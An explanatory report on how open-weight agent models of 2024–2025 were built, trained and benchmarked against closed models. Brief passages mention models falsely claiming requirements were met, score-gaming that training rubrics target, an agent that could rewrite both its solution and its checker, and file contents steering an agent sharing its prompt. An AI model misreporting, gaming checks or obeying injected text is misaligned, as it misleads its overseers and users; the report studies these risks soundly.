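# Open-weight AI models as agents: how far they closed the gap with closed models, 2024–2025

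## Open-weight models, agents and the question of who can deploy them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and others can use it only through a service such as a chat app or programming interface. Between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, released open-weight language models built to act as agents, which call tools, write and test software, and work through multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. The main companies were DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax. The scores these companies published came close to those of the best closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

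Both groups have advanced considerably since then. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall as of December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, and Amazon's Ergo first among American open-weight models.

Almost anyone may be able to deploy a capable autonomous agent if a model that anyone can download performs nearly as well as the best closed model. That depends on what the download contains and what else an agent needs.

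### What counts as open

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, defined "widely available" weights in a July 2024 report as those the public can download, from the internet or in some other way. The definition does not require developers to release the training data or training code.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more before it will call an AI system open source. Version 1.0 of its AI definition requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. A developer may withhold data it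 cannot share but must describe it fully.

Hardly any well-known model meets the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data information the definition requires. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K2's weights from two stages of training, along with *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report that explains the training methods down to the equations. But the report sorts the 15.5 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one) into four broad domains without listing its sources. Moonshot still calls the model open-source, as Meta does with its Llama models, but "open-weight" is the accurate term for both.

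Some agent models are fully open. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a family of six, unrelated to Moonshot's K2, whose developers set out to release the data, intermediate training states and design decisions that others withhold. Missing data hinders people who want to rebuild or audit a model, but it matters less to those who only want to run an agent, because a model runs just as well for users who don't know what went into it.

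Alibaba is hard to classify as an open or closed developer. Its Qwen family includes probably the best-known range of small downloadable models, but from January 2025 Alibaba withheld the weights of its largest line, Max. In 2025, Qwen3-Max was closed while its siblings for images and audio were open-weight, according to *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The pattern held into 2026, when Alibaba offered the less capable Qwen3.6-27B for download and kept the flagships on its own servers, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. In August 2026, Alibaba released Max weights for the first time, with Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the downloadable version lacks the hosted version's image and video input and its million-token window.

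The term "open-weight" applies to a particular set of files rather than to a company, a model family or even a model name, since "Qwen3.8-Max" now refers to two different things. OpenAI and Google, for example, built their businesses on closed models but have also released open-weight ones (gpt-oss and Gemma). A score for Qwen3-Max is therefore not direct evidence of how well the models people could download in 2025 performed, and a hosted model's score may not apply to the downloadable version with the same name.

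Many people use open-weight models only through a hosted service, which is convenient but gives them less control over the model. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that the model behind the service name "deepseek-chat" changed five times during 2025. Products built on that name switched to the new model each time, while anyone who had downloaded the V3 files could keep using V3.

### What the model does and what the harness does

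An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until the task is done. Its actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, a command or a search. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the tools, instructions, memory and limits.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) illustrates the division of labour with an example in which a user asks Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

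1. *Goal.* The harness assembles a prompt. Besides the user's request it contains general instructions, a description of each available tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder.
2. *Tool call.* The model reads all this and produces a short piece of structured text: use the tool named "shell", with the command "cat README.md", which prints the file's contents.
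3. *Result.* The harness runs the command and appends the output to the prompt, with an identifying number that ties it to the request.
4. *Next call.* The harness sends the whole prompt, now longer, back to the model. The model can ask for another command, such as one that edits the file, and the cycle repeats until it produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call. Here that message tells the user that the diagram is in place.

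The model only produces text and never accesses the disk itself. Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API to Complete Tool Calls* tells customers that the model picks a tool and fills in the details, and their own application has to carry out the request.

The harness also manages memory. Codex sends the full history with every request, and a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, so the history can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Before that happens, the harness replaces the history with a condensed version. The harness also limits what the agent can do, but these limits may not cover every tool. Codex restricts commands that go through its own shell tool, but tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions.

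The third layer is the serving software, which runs the model and turns its output into usable requests. A tool call has to follow an exact format, and models sometimes get it wrong. For K2, Moonshot wrote a module named "enforcer" that detects the marker opening a tool call and then allows only tokens that fit the template. The module is a separate program that runs alongside the model, so it is not included in the weights.

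Harnesses are easy to get. Codex CLI's code is public, and Bolin notes that a user can point it at any server that follows the same interface. In August 2026 DeepSeek adapted its open-weight V4-Pro to work with Codex CLI and supplied a setup script, so a person can run a Chinese open-weight model inside a harness from an American closed-model company.

### Total and active parameters

Most of the open-weight agents of 2025 are mixture-of-experts models. A conventional ("dense") model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a large part of each layer is divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects only a few of them for each token.

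Such a model therefore has two sizes: its total number of parameters and the number active for any one token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these as 671 billion and 37 billion. Kimi K2 has more parameters in total, at 1.04 trillion, but fewer active, at 32.6 billion, or about 3%. Most of its layers have 384 experts, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and both models use eight of them at a time plus one that is always on. Model names often include both sizes. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active.

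Active parameters roughly determine how much arithmetic each token requires, and total parameters determine how much memory the model needs. K2 uses about a twelfth as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, but needs more than two and a half times the memory at the same numerical precision. A mixture-of-experts model is therefore cheap to run only for an owner who already has machines with the large amount of memory it needs.

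Building models this way can reduce the computation needed to train them. In small-scale experiments, Moonshot's researchers kept the number of active experts at eight and varied the total. A model with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much training computation as one with 384 to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. *K2-Horizon* compares finished models trained on the same data. One with 36 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, matched or came within a few points of a dense 32-billion-parameter model on every benchmark. According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), the company had considered the design for Llama 3.1 but chose a dense model because it was safer for stable training.

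### The releases

These were the main open-weight releases from July 2024 to December 2025. Where a release came in several sizes, the entry is for the largest downloadable model.

| Model | Developer | Released | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion | all |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Alibaba | November 2024 | 32 billion | all |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
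| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 480 billion | 35 billion |
| GLM-4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | Z.ai | July, September and December 2025 | about 355 billion | 32 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |
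| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | October 2025 | 230 billion | 10 billion |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 685 billion | 37 billion |

The emphasis on agents came in the middle of this period. In 2024, Meta already listed tool use among Llama 3.1's strengths and hoped developers would build agents with it. DeepSeek-R1, known for reasoning at length before answering, gained tool calling on DeepSeek's own service only with the May 2025 update. Three months later, DeepSeek (2025) introduced V3.1 as "our first step toward the agent era". By November, Moonshot was advertising K2 Thinking on NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) page as stable over 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls.

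### From a narrow gap to an agent for everyone

In July 2024, US officials described open-weight models as broadening the availability of AI tools to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals (fact sheet for the NTIA report, NTIA, 2024). That modest claim is hard to dispute. The stronger claim, that a narrower gap between open and closed models lets almost anyone deploy a capable autonomous agent, depends on four steps, all of which must hold.

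1. *Open-weight models reached agent scores close to the frontier.* There is good evidence for this, with some room for argument about what the frontier is. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Alibaba's developers measured 67% for Qwen3-Coder and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*. But Sonnet 4 was not Anthropic's largest model at the time. Moonshot's chart for the same test has Claude Opus 4 at 72.5% and Kimi K2 at 65.8%. Estimates in months have the same difficulty, including the average lag of around three months that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives for October 2025.

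2. *The scores reflect ability.* A score belongs to a model and a harness together. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, K2 scored 25% in the benchmark's default harness and 30% in Moonshot's own. The weights were identical. Five points is a lot when the gap under discussion is one point, even allowing for the fact that these are different benchmarks.

3. *Having the weights is enough to deploy the model.* An engineer writing in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tried to reproduce K2's tool calling with vLLM, a widely used free program for serving models. On Moonshot's own service, a test of 4,000 requests had produced 1,286 tool calls without a single formatting error. The first attempt on vLLM was, in the engineer's word, "broken", with the published weights. Size is the other obstacle: Meta conceded on the day of release that Llama 3.1 405B would be "challenging"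 for the average developer to use. Paying a hosting company gets around both problems, but then the hosting company has the weights and the customer has an account.

4. *Whoever holds the weights decides how they are used.* As far as the original developer is concerned, this is the firmest of the four. Developers who publish weights can neither see what users do with them nor take them back, as NTIA points out, and removing the files from a website does not help once people have copies to pass on. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server. It is less clear that the control which the developer gives up passes intact to the person running the agent. In the Codex example the contents of the README went into the same prompt as the user's request. Whoever wrote that file had a chance to influence what the agent did next.

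"Capable" is also ambiguous in this argument, because the gap compares open-weight models with closed ones while both are improving, whereas an agent's usefulness or danger depends on what it can do. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks the model second of the 67 it was tracking when the model was released in July 2024, and 169th of 248 now. The model was very near the frontier at release but is weak by present standards. An open-weight model can also fall further behind the leaders and still do work that no model could do a year earlier.

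## How open-weight developers trained their models to act

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. According to *Kimi K2*, such text contains few records of anyone working through a job with software tools, reading each result and deciding what to do next, and these records are costly to produce in quantity. Developers who wanted to train agents therefore had to generate much of this data themselves, largely using other language models. They used most of it in post-training, the stage that shapes how a pre-trained model behaves.

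### From a correct call to a finished task

Some chat models of 2024 could already call functions, for example to look up tomorrow's weather in Beijing.

A developer can train this skill one call at a time. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report from Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and Tsinghua University, describes how. The developers mark the correct call, $a_t^*$, for every step $t$ of a task. The model sees everything up to that step and produces its own call, $a_t$. It earns a reward only if its call matches the marked one in every field:

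$$R_t = 1 \text{ if } a_t \text{ is well formed and } a_t = a_t^*, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

GLM-4.5 also went through training in which the model works through the entire task before it gets any reward:

$$R = 1 \text{ if } a_1,\dots,a_T \text{ are all well formed and the task is complete, otherwise } 0$$

The whole-task rule has no marked answer, so a model receives the full reward for completing the task by any route. That includes finding a shortcut or recovering from an error in a way nobody marked, which would receive no reward under the step-by-step rule. This is the main difference between training a chat model to call functions and training an agent.

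The whole-task rule takes more resources to apply because the model needs an environment with tools that respond, and the developer needs a way to check whether the task is complete. Z.ai checked some tasks with fixed rules and others with a language model as judge.

### Kimi K2's invented workplaces

Moonshot's researchers first downloaded from GitHub the specifications of more than 3,000 real tools written for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to language models. A specification gives a tool's name, purpose and inputs. The researchers then used language models to invent more than 20,000 other tools. They began with broad categories such as financial trading and robot control, split each into narrower fields, and generated tools for each field.

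Transport logistics was one of the categories. To take a made-up example that follows Moonshot's steps, suppose one field within it is parcel delivery, and a model writes four tools for that field: find a shipment, list free delivery slots, rebook a delivery, and refund a fee. No courier company is behind these tools.

Moonshot next generated thousands of agents to use the tools, each with a different combination of instructions and tools. The courier agent's instructions might allow it to rebook any delivery but to refund the fee only when a parcel is more than five days late.

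Moonshot then generated tasks for each agent, from simple to complex, and paired each task with a rubric listing the criteria for success, the expected pattern of tool use and intermediate checkpoints. In the courier's task, a customer whose parcel is two days late wants it delivered on Friday and the fee refunded. The rubric might require the agent to look up the shipment before changing anything, book the Friday delivery and refuse the refund.

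To run the task, a language model plays the customer, with a personality and a manner of speaking. This customer is curt and gives the order number only when asked. A simulator stands in for the tools, returning plausible results and tracking changes, so a slot the agent books early in the conversation is no longer free later. It also varies the outcomes at random and includes partial failures. For example, the rebooking tool might time out, and the agent would have to check whether the booking went through before trying again.

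Finally, a language model judges the record of the run against the rubric. Moonshot adds the run to the training set if the agent booked Friday and explained why it could not refund the fee, but discards it if the agent gave the customer a refund to end the argument. This process produced tens of thousands of examples, which K2 learned to imitate in supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good behaviour).

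Everything in the courier example is simulated, including the verdict. If the simulator behaves unlike a real booking system, or the judge misses a mistake, K2 learns the error. Moonshot acknowledges that simulations have limited fidelity. For programming tasks, it also used real sandboxes, which are isolated computers that run the agent's code against tests.

### Rewards from checks and from the model itself

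Imitation can teach a model to do only what the recorded runs contain. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. For this training, Moonshot assembled a large collection of tasks with automatic checks, including mathematics, logic puzzles such as Sudoku, programming problems, and instructions with measurable requirements such as a length limit. Software tasks came from GitHub, with tests for the model's changes, and Moonshot's system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. Model outputs sometimes include false claims that a requirement was met, so Moonshot added a separate check for them.

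For each problem, K2 produces $K$ attempts. Attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and training minimises the following quantity, averaged over problems:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\left(r_i-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward over the attempts, $q_i$ is the model's probability of producing attempt $i$ before the update, and $p_i$ is its current probability. The bracket is zero when the logarithm equals $(r_i-\bar r)/\tau$. Training therefore raises the probability of attempts that beat the average and lowers the rest, and a larger $\tau$ makes these changes smaller.

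Suppose that at this stage a program checks the final booking in the courier task, and two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25. The two successful attempts score 0.75 above it, so they become considerably more likely, and the six failures become slightly less likely. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every reward would equal the average and K2 would learn nothing from the task. Moonshot therefore chose mathematics and logic problems of moderate difficulty, judged by how often the fine-tuned model could solve them. Z.ai's researchers found that the right difficulty changes as a model improves. In mathematics experiments on a smaller model, progress levelled off on moderate problems and resumed when they switched to problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight but could solve at least once in 512 attempts.

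Many tasks have no automatic check. A program can confirm that the courier agent booked Friday, but it can't easily check whether the agent explained the refusal clearly and politely. To judge these qualities, K2 compares pairs of its own answers against written rubrics. Some rubrics set out general values, some target known ways of gaming the score, and others, written by people, cover particular situations.

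A model that grades its own answers could drift towards rewarding its own biases. To counter this, Moonshot kept retraining the grading side of K2 on tasks with automatic checks, so that its judgements stayed tied to verifiable results. This approach relies on improvements in judging mathematics and code carrying over to qualities such as tact. They may partly do so, but this is a weaker guarantee than a pass-or-fail test.

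Long agent runs also leave expensive processors idle while an agent waits for a virtual machine to respond. Moonshot ran many attempts at once and paused the longest ones until the next round of training. Z.ai assigned some processors to generating runs and others to updating the model, so neither group had to wait for the other.

### Separate specialists, then one model

K2's reinforcement learning covered all these kinds of task together. Z.ai instead trained three separate versions of GLM-4.5, for reasoning, agent work and general chat. Each began with a small set of examples and then went through its own reinforcement learning. The three specialists generated millions of examples, and Z.ai trained a single model on them. The developers call this self-distillation. (Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.)

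They also repeated the process within agent training. When reinforcement learning stopped improving the model, they replaced the original starting examples with runs from the improved model, trained a new starting model on those runs, and resumed reinforcement learning on harder tasks.

DeepSeek used the same approach with more specialists. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists six: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent work, agentic coding and agentic search. A model trained on the specialists' output was slightly weaker than the specialists, but further reinforcement learning effectively eliminated the difference. DeepSeek argues that open models had done poorly on hard tasks partly because their developers used too little computation in post-training. It reports that V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of the cost of pre-training.

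### Where the environments came from

Programming was the easiest kind of work to turn into training tasks, because GitHub already holds millions of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. A pull request often comes with a description of the problem, a fix written by a person, and tests. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax all used pull requests to create training tasks.

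The difficult part is recreating the software's original environment so that the tests run. DeepSeek used an agent powered by V3.2 to install the packages and run the tests. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. It built tens of thousands of environments this way, in languages including Python, Java, Go and C++.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a similar process in which the reward depends on the kind of code change. For a bug fix, the model has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. For a new feature, MiniMax uses the tests added with the feature, since older tests don't cover the new code. For a speed improvement, it looks for tests that show a stable and significant difference in performance. MiniMax also inserts extra bugs into existing projects to make harder tasks.

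Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder in 20,000 independent environments running in parallel on its own cloud, according to Qwen's announcement of the model. In these environments, the model planned, used tools and responded to feedback over many turns. The Decoder's *Qwen3 Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date* adds that the model trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code, and that Alibaba used the earlier Qwen2.5-Coder to clean and rewrite the data.

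Outside programming, DeepSeek invented environments as Moonshot had, but relied more on ordinary code. An agent received a category, such as travel planning, and collected data from the web into a database. It wrote functions to query the database, and these functions became the tools. Then it proposed a simple task and wrote two programs, one to solve the task and one to check the answer. The solving program could reach the data only through the tools, so a model with the same tools could do the task too. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised one of the programs. Once the solution passed, the agent made the task harder and repeated the process.

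In one example task DeepSeek published, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions is laborious, but a short program can check whether a given plan does.

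DeepSeek kept only the tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. A program checks the answers, so a persuasive but wrong answer is less likely to pass than it would be with K2's judge model. The program can still be wrong, because the agent that wrote it also wrote the solution and could change either one to make them agree.

To test whether training in these invented environments helped elsewhere, the developers took a version of V3.2 that had been through only supervised fine-tuning and gave it reinforcement learning on the invented tasks alone. It improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments it had not trained in. An earlier model, V3.2-Exp, whose agent training had covered only search and code, showed no such gain.

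That is hard to reconcile with *GLM-4.5*, whose developers also trained their model on search and programming tasks and found that this improved general tool use. DeepSeek's evidence is more specific, but V3.2-Exp was a separate finished model, so it may have differed in more than the kind of tasks it practiced. Invented environments supplied only about 5% of V3.2's roughly 85,000 agent tasks, and most of the rest were search and coding tasks with real tools.

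Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTools*, provide some independent evidence that training with invented tools can help. They trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on runs in which a language model simulated the tools, and scores improved on several benchmarks, including some with real tools.

The published figures are hard to compare, because the developers counted different things:

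| Model | Training tokens | Agent training material |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | over 23,000 tools; tens of thousands of example runs; over 10,000 sandboxes at once |
| GLM-4.5 | 23 trillion | part of a set of millions of fine-tuning examples |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7.5 trillion | 20,000 environments at once |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.95 trillion, on top of DeepSeek-V3.1's training | 24,667 coding, 50,275 search, 5,908 code-interpreter and 4,417 general tasks |
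| MiniMax-M2 | 29.2 trillion | environments built from GitHub pull requests |

Alibaba's system could run 20,000 environments at once, while DeepSeek's 1,827 environments are all distinct, each with its own data and tools. Alibaba's larger number therefore does not mean that Qwen3-Coder was trained on a wider variety of environments.

### Reasoning between tool calls

DeepSeek-R1 discarded its reasoning when the next message arrived. That suits a conversation, but the next message an agent receives is usually the result of its own tool call. DeepSeek found that a model that discarded its reasoning this way had to reason through the whole problem again after every call.

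The alternative is interleaved thinking, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reasons about the result and continues, with its earlier reasoning still in context. MacStories' *On MiniMax M2 and LLMs with Interleaved Thinking Steps* credits Anthropic with pioneering this in Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. By the end of that year, three open-weight developers had adopted it in MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2. V3.2 keeps its reasoning while tool results come in and drops it only when the user sends a new message, but it still keeps the record of tool calls and results.

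DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and examples of tool use without reasoning, but needed examples that combined them. It wrote instructions telling the model to call tools in the middle of its reasoning. The model did this only some of the time, but occasional successes are enough for reinforcement learning.

MiniMax (2025) compared M2's performance when software kept its earlier reasoning and when software discarded it. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, M2 scored 87 with the reasoning and 64 without it. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, it scored 44.0 with the reasoning and 31.4 without it. The difference on SWE-bench Verified was much smaller, at 69.4 against 67.2.

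These figures show how much a user can lose by running M2 in software that drops its reasoning. They don't show that interleaved thinking is the best way to train an agent, because M2 was trained with its reasoning in view and the test removed it. According to MiniMax, many users were running the model without its reasoning. A widely used OpenAI interface couldn't pass reasoning back to the model. Anthropic's interface could, but many applications built on it left the reasoning out. MiniMax has an interest in this claim, since its post recommends its own service as the remedy, but DeepSeek reports a similar problem. Some harnesses, including Roo Code and Terminus, present tool results as user messages, which can cause V3.2 to drop its reasoning. DeepSeek advises people to use the model without reasoning in those harnesses. With either model, someone who runs the right weights in a popular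 harness could get a noticeably worse agent than the one in the developer's published results.

Interleaved runs can be long. The announcement of Kimi K2 Thinking describes the model solving a PhD-level mathematics problem through 23 rounds of reasoning and tool calls. In web-search tests, Moonshot allowed the model up to 300 steps, each with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning. When the accumulated text exceeded the model's 256,000-token context window, the harness hid all earlier tool outputs.

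The announcement gives much less detail on how the model learned to do this. It explains that Moonshot stored part of the model at low precision during post-training so that it would lose little accuracy when compressed. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* lists the specific training methods and the datasets as undisclosed.

### What others could copy

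The developers published their methods more freely than their materials. A competent team could follow Moonshot's steps for inventing tools and tasks, or DeepSeek's for writing environments with their own checks. Some of the supporting software is also public, including Slime, Z.ai's framework for reinforcement learning, and Moonshot's program for distributing K2's updated weights across a training cluster in less than 30 seconds. Alibaba published Qwen3-Coder with a harness that it adapted from Google's openly licensed Gemini CLI, as Simon Willison notes.

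The main gap in what open-weight developers disclose is their training data. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) cite DeepSeek-V4 as typical. Its weights are open, and its paper has more than 50 pages on the model's design and training, but only two paragraphs on the data.

Researchers outside these companies have filled part of the gap. Castellani and colleagues released 73,883 simulated tools, 6,800 environments and 79,925 tasks with checks, along with the software that produced them. They released more invented tools than Moonshot reported for K2, though the number of tools is a poor measure of their quality.

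Raoof and colleagues published their entire training recipe, including the data, code and models. They ran more than 100 experiments, changing one stage at a time, so their work is in some respects more informative than the companies' reports, which mostly describe what worked. In the main series, they generated 10,000 example runs for each variation and trained the small Qwen3-8B model on them.

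The source of the training tasks mattered most. A model trained on tasks from the best of 95 sources fixed 32% of a set of 100 software bugs, while one trained on tasks from the lowest-ranked source fixed none. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest benchmark scores of the five models that generated runs for training, but models trained on its runs did worst. Those trained on runs from the open-weight GLM-4.7 did best, just ahead of those trained on runs from Kimi K2.5. Discarding runs of fewer than five turns also helped, even when the total amount of training text stayed the same.

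They also tested training on examples first and then using reinforcement learning, as Moonshot and Z.ai had done. Qwen3-8B initially averaged 2.7% across three benchmarks. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to only 3.6%, because the model almost never succeeded and so had few successes to reinforce. Training on examples raised the average to 15.1%, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 21.7%. For this small model, the most useful practice tasks at that stage were short Python puzzles with solutions of about 20 lines, which worked better than tasks based on real software projects.

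The final recipe uses 100,000 runs. Qwen3-32B trained on them averaged 44.8% across seven agent benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier model with open data.

A university group can do some of this training. Each 10,000-run experiment took 160 GPU-hours, and the main reinforcement-learning run used 24 processors for about 46 hours. But the group had the resources for reinforcement learning only on the 8-billion-parameter model, and does not know whether the same recipe would work at 32 billion, let alone at the size of K2. The recipe also covers only post-training. It starts with a model that Alibaba has already trained and uses runs that Z.ai's model produced, so even this open recipe depends on companies continuing to publish their weights.

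## Tool calling and web search: the scores nearest to parity

In June 2024, the best closed model on a new test of customer-service agents completed 61% of the tasks in a simulated shop, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B completed 15%. In July 2025, on an extended version of the test, the open-weight Kimi K2 averaged 66.1% and the closed Claude Opus 4 averaged 67.6%, though the significance of this near-tie depends on how the test defines success.

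### One customer, from request to final check

Yao, Shinn and colleagues built the original test, *τ-bench* (2024), at Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. It simulates an airline and an online shop. The shop simulation has 115 tasks, a written policy, 15 tools for the agent, and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. The shop's policy, which is in the agent's prompt, allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent can't do both.

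A language model plays Davis from a script that the agent never sees. In the script, she is sad, in debt and very brief, and she has to raise both requests together. If she can have only one, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to hear both amounts.

The agent looks up the order and the prices with its tools. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should tell Davis both figures, get her confirmation and call the return tool with the right order number, item number and credit card.

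When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the only correct final state and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. This makes grading fast and objective, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss policy violations. An agent that broke the policy by returning the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would still pass.

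The shop tasks also depend less on the policy than the airline tasks do. Removing the policy from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points on the shop tasks, which it could mostly handle by common sense, and by 22.4 points on the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and cancellations are harder to guess.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the shop and the airline and added a phone company whose customers have tools of their own. In a simple case, the software switches a simulated phone to airplane mode and the customer complains that mobile data isn't working. The agent can read the customer's account but can't operate the phone, so it has to talk the customer through finding the setting and turning it off. A program then checks whether the phone is connected. The 114 tasks each combine between two and nine such faults.

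Much of the difficulty was in talking the customer through the fix. When the agent could operate the phone directly, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points higher and o4-mini's 25 points higher.

### Tests of calls and searches

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard checks a call by comparing its structure with the expected one instead of running it, according to *From Failure to Mastery* (2026). This makes it practical to test a great many calls. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) explains that the first two versions covered single requests and the third added conversations with several turns and steps. The fourth version added agent tasks that involve web search and memory.

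ACEBench has about 2,000 test items in English and Chinese and covers 4,500 programming interfaces. Some items are ordinary requests, some are ambiguous or lack necessary information, and some are multi-step tasks in a simulated environment.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests web research. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find, and an agent may need to go through tens or hundreds of websites, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025). *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) notes that the people who wrote the questions confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't answer them.

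### The scores, release by release

The developers of open-weight models published all the scores below, including those for their closed competitors. The July 2025 figures come from *Kimi K2* and *GLM-4.5*, and the December figures from *GLM-5* (2026). VentureBeat reported Moonshot's result for K2 Thinking.

| Open-weight model | Test | Score | Closed models in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
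| Kimi K2, July 2025 | τ²-bench | 66.1 | Claude Opus 4: 67.6 |
| | ACEBench, English | 76.5 | GPT-4.1: 80.1; Claude Sonnet 4: 76.2; Claude Opus 4: 75.6 |
| GLM-4.5, July 2025 | τ-bench, shop | 79.7 | Claude Opus 4: 81.4; Claude Sonnet 4: 80.5; o3: 70.4 |
| | τ-bench, airline | 60.4 | Claude Sonnet 4: 60.0; Claude Opus 4: 59.6; o3: 52.0 |
| | Berkeley leaderboard, version 3 | 77.8 | Claude Sonnet 4: 75.2; Claude Opus 4: 74.4; o3: 72.4 |
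| | BrowseComp | 26.4 | o3: 49.7; Grok 4: 32.6; Claude Opus 4: 18.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | BrowseComp | 60.2 | GPT-5: lower |
| GLM-4.7, December 2025 | BrowseComp | 52.0 | Gemini 3 Pro: 37.8; Claude Opus 4.5: 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | BrowseComp | 51.4 | the same two scores |

Moonshot claims that K2 substantially outperformed every model it was compared with on τ²-bench and ACEBench, but in Moonshot's own table, Opus 4 scored higher on τ²-bench and GPT-4.1 on ACEBench.

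The near-tie on τ²-bench also comes from averaging large differences in opposite directions. K2 trailed Opus 4 by 11 points on the shop tasks (70.6 to 81.8) and by 3.5 on the airline tasks, but led by almost 9 on the phone tasks (65.8 to 57.0).

Moonshot ran every model without extended reasoning. This was a fair way to compare K2, which had no such mode, with models that had one. But Opus 4 scored its 67.6 with a major feature switched off, so the figures don't measure how far K2 was from the best closed agent available that month.

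Z.ai's comparison included reasoning models such as o3, and GLM-4.5 still scored about level with the Claude models. The airline result is imprecise, however, because that part of the test has only 50 tasks. Each task is worth two points, and GLM-4.5's lead over Sonnet 4 is only a fifth of a task. *Klear-AgentForge* also found that τ-bench results vary substantially from run to run.

Open-weight models, by contrast, were weak at web search in the summer of 2025 but improved very quickly. In July, GLM-4.5 answered about half as many BrowseComp questions as o3, and K2 scored 7.9 in Z.ai's test. MiniMax-M2 had reached 44.0 by October, and K2 Thinking reached 60.2 in November.

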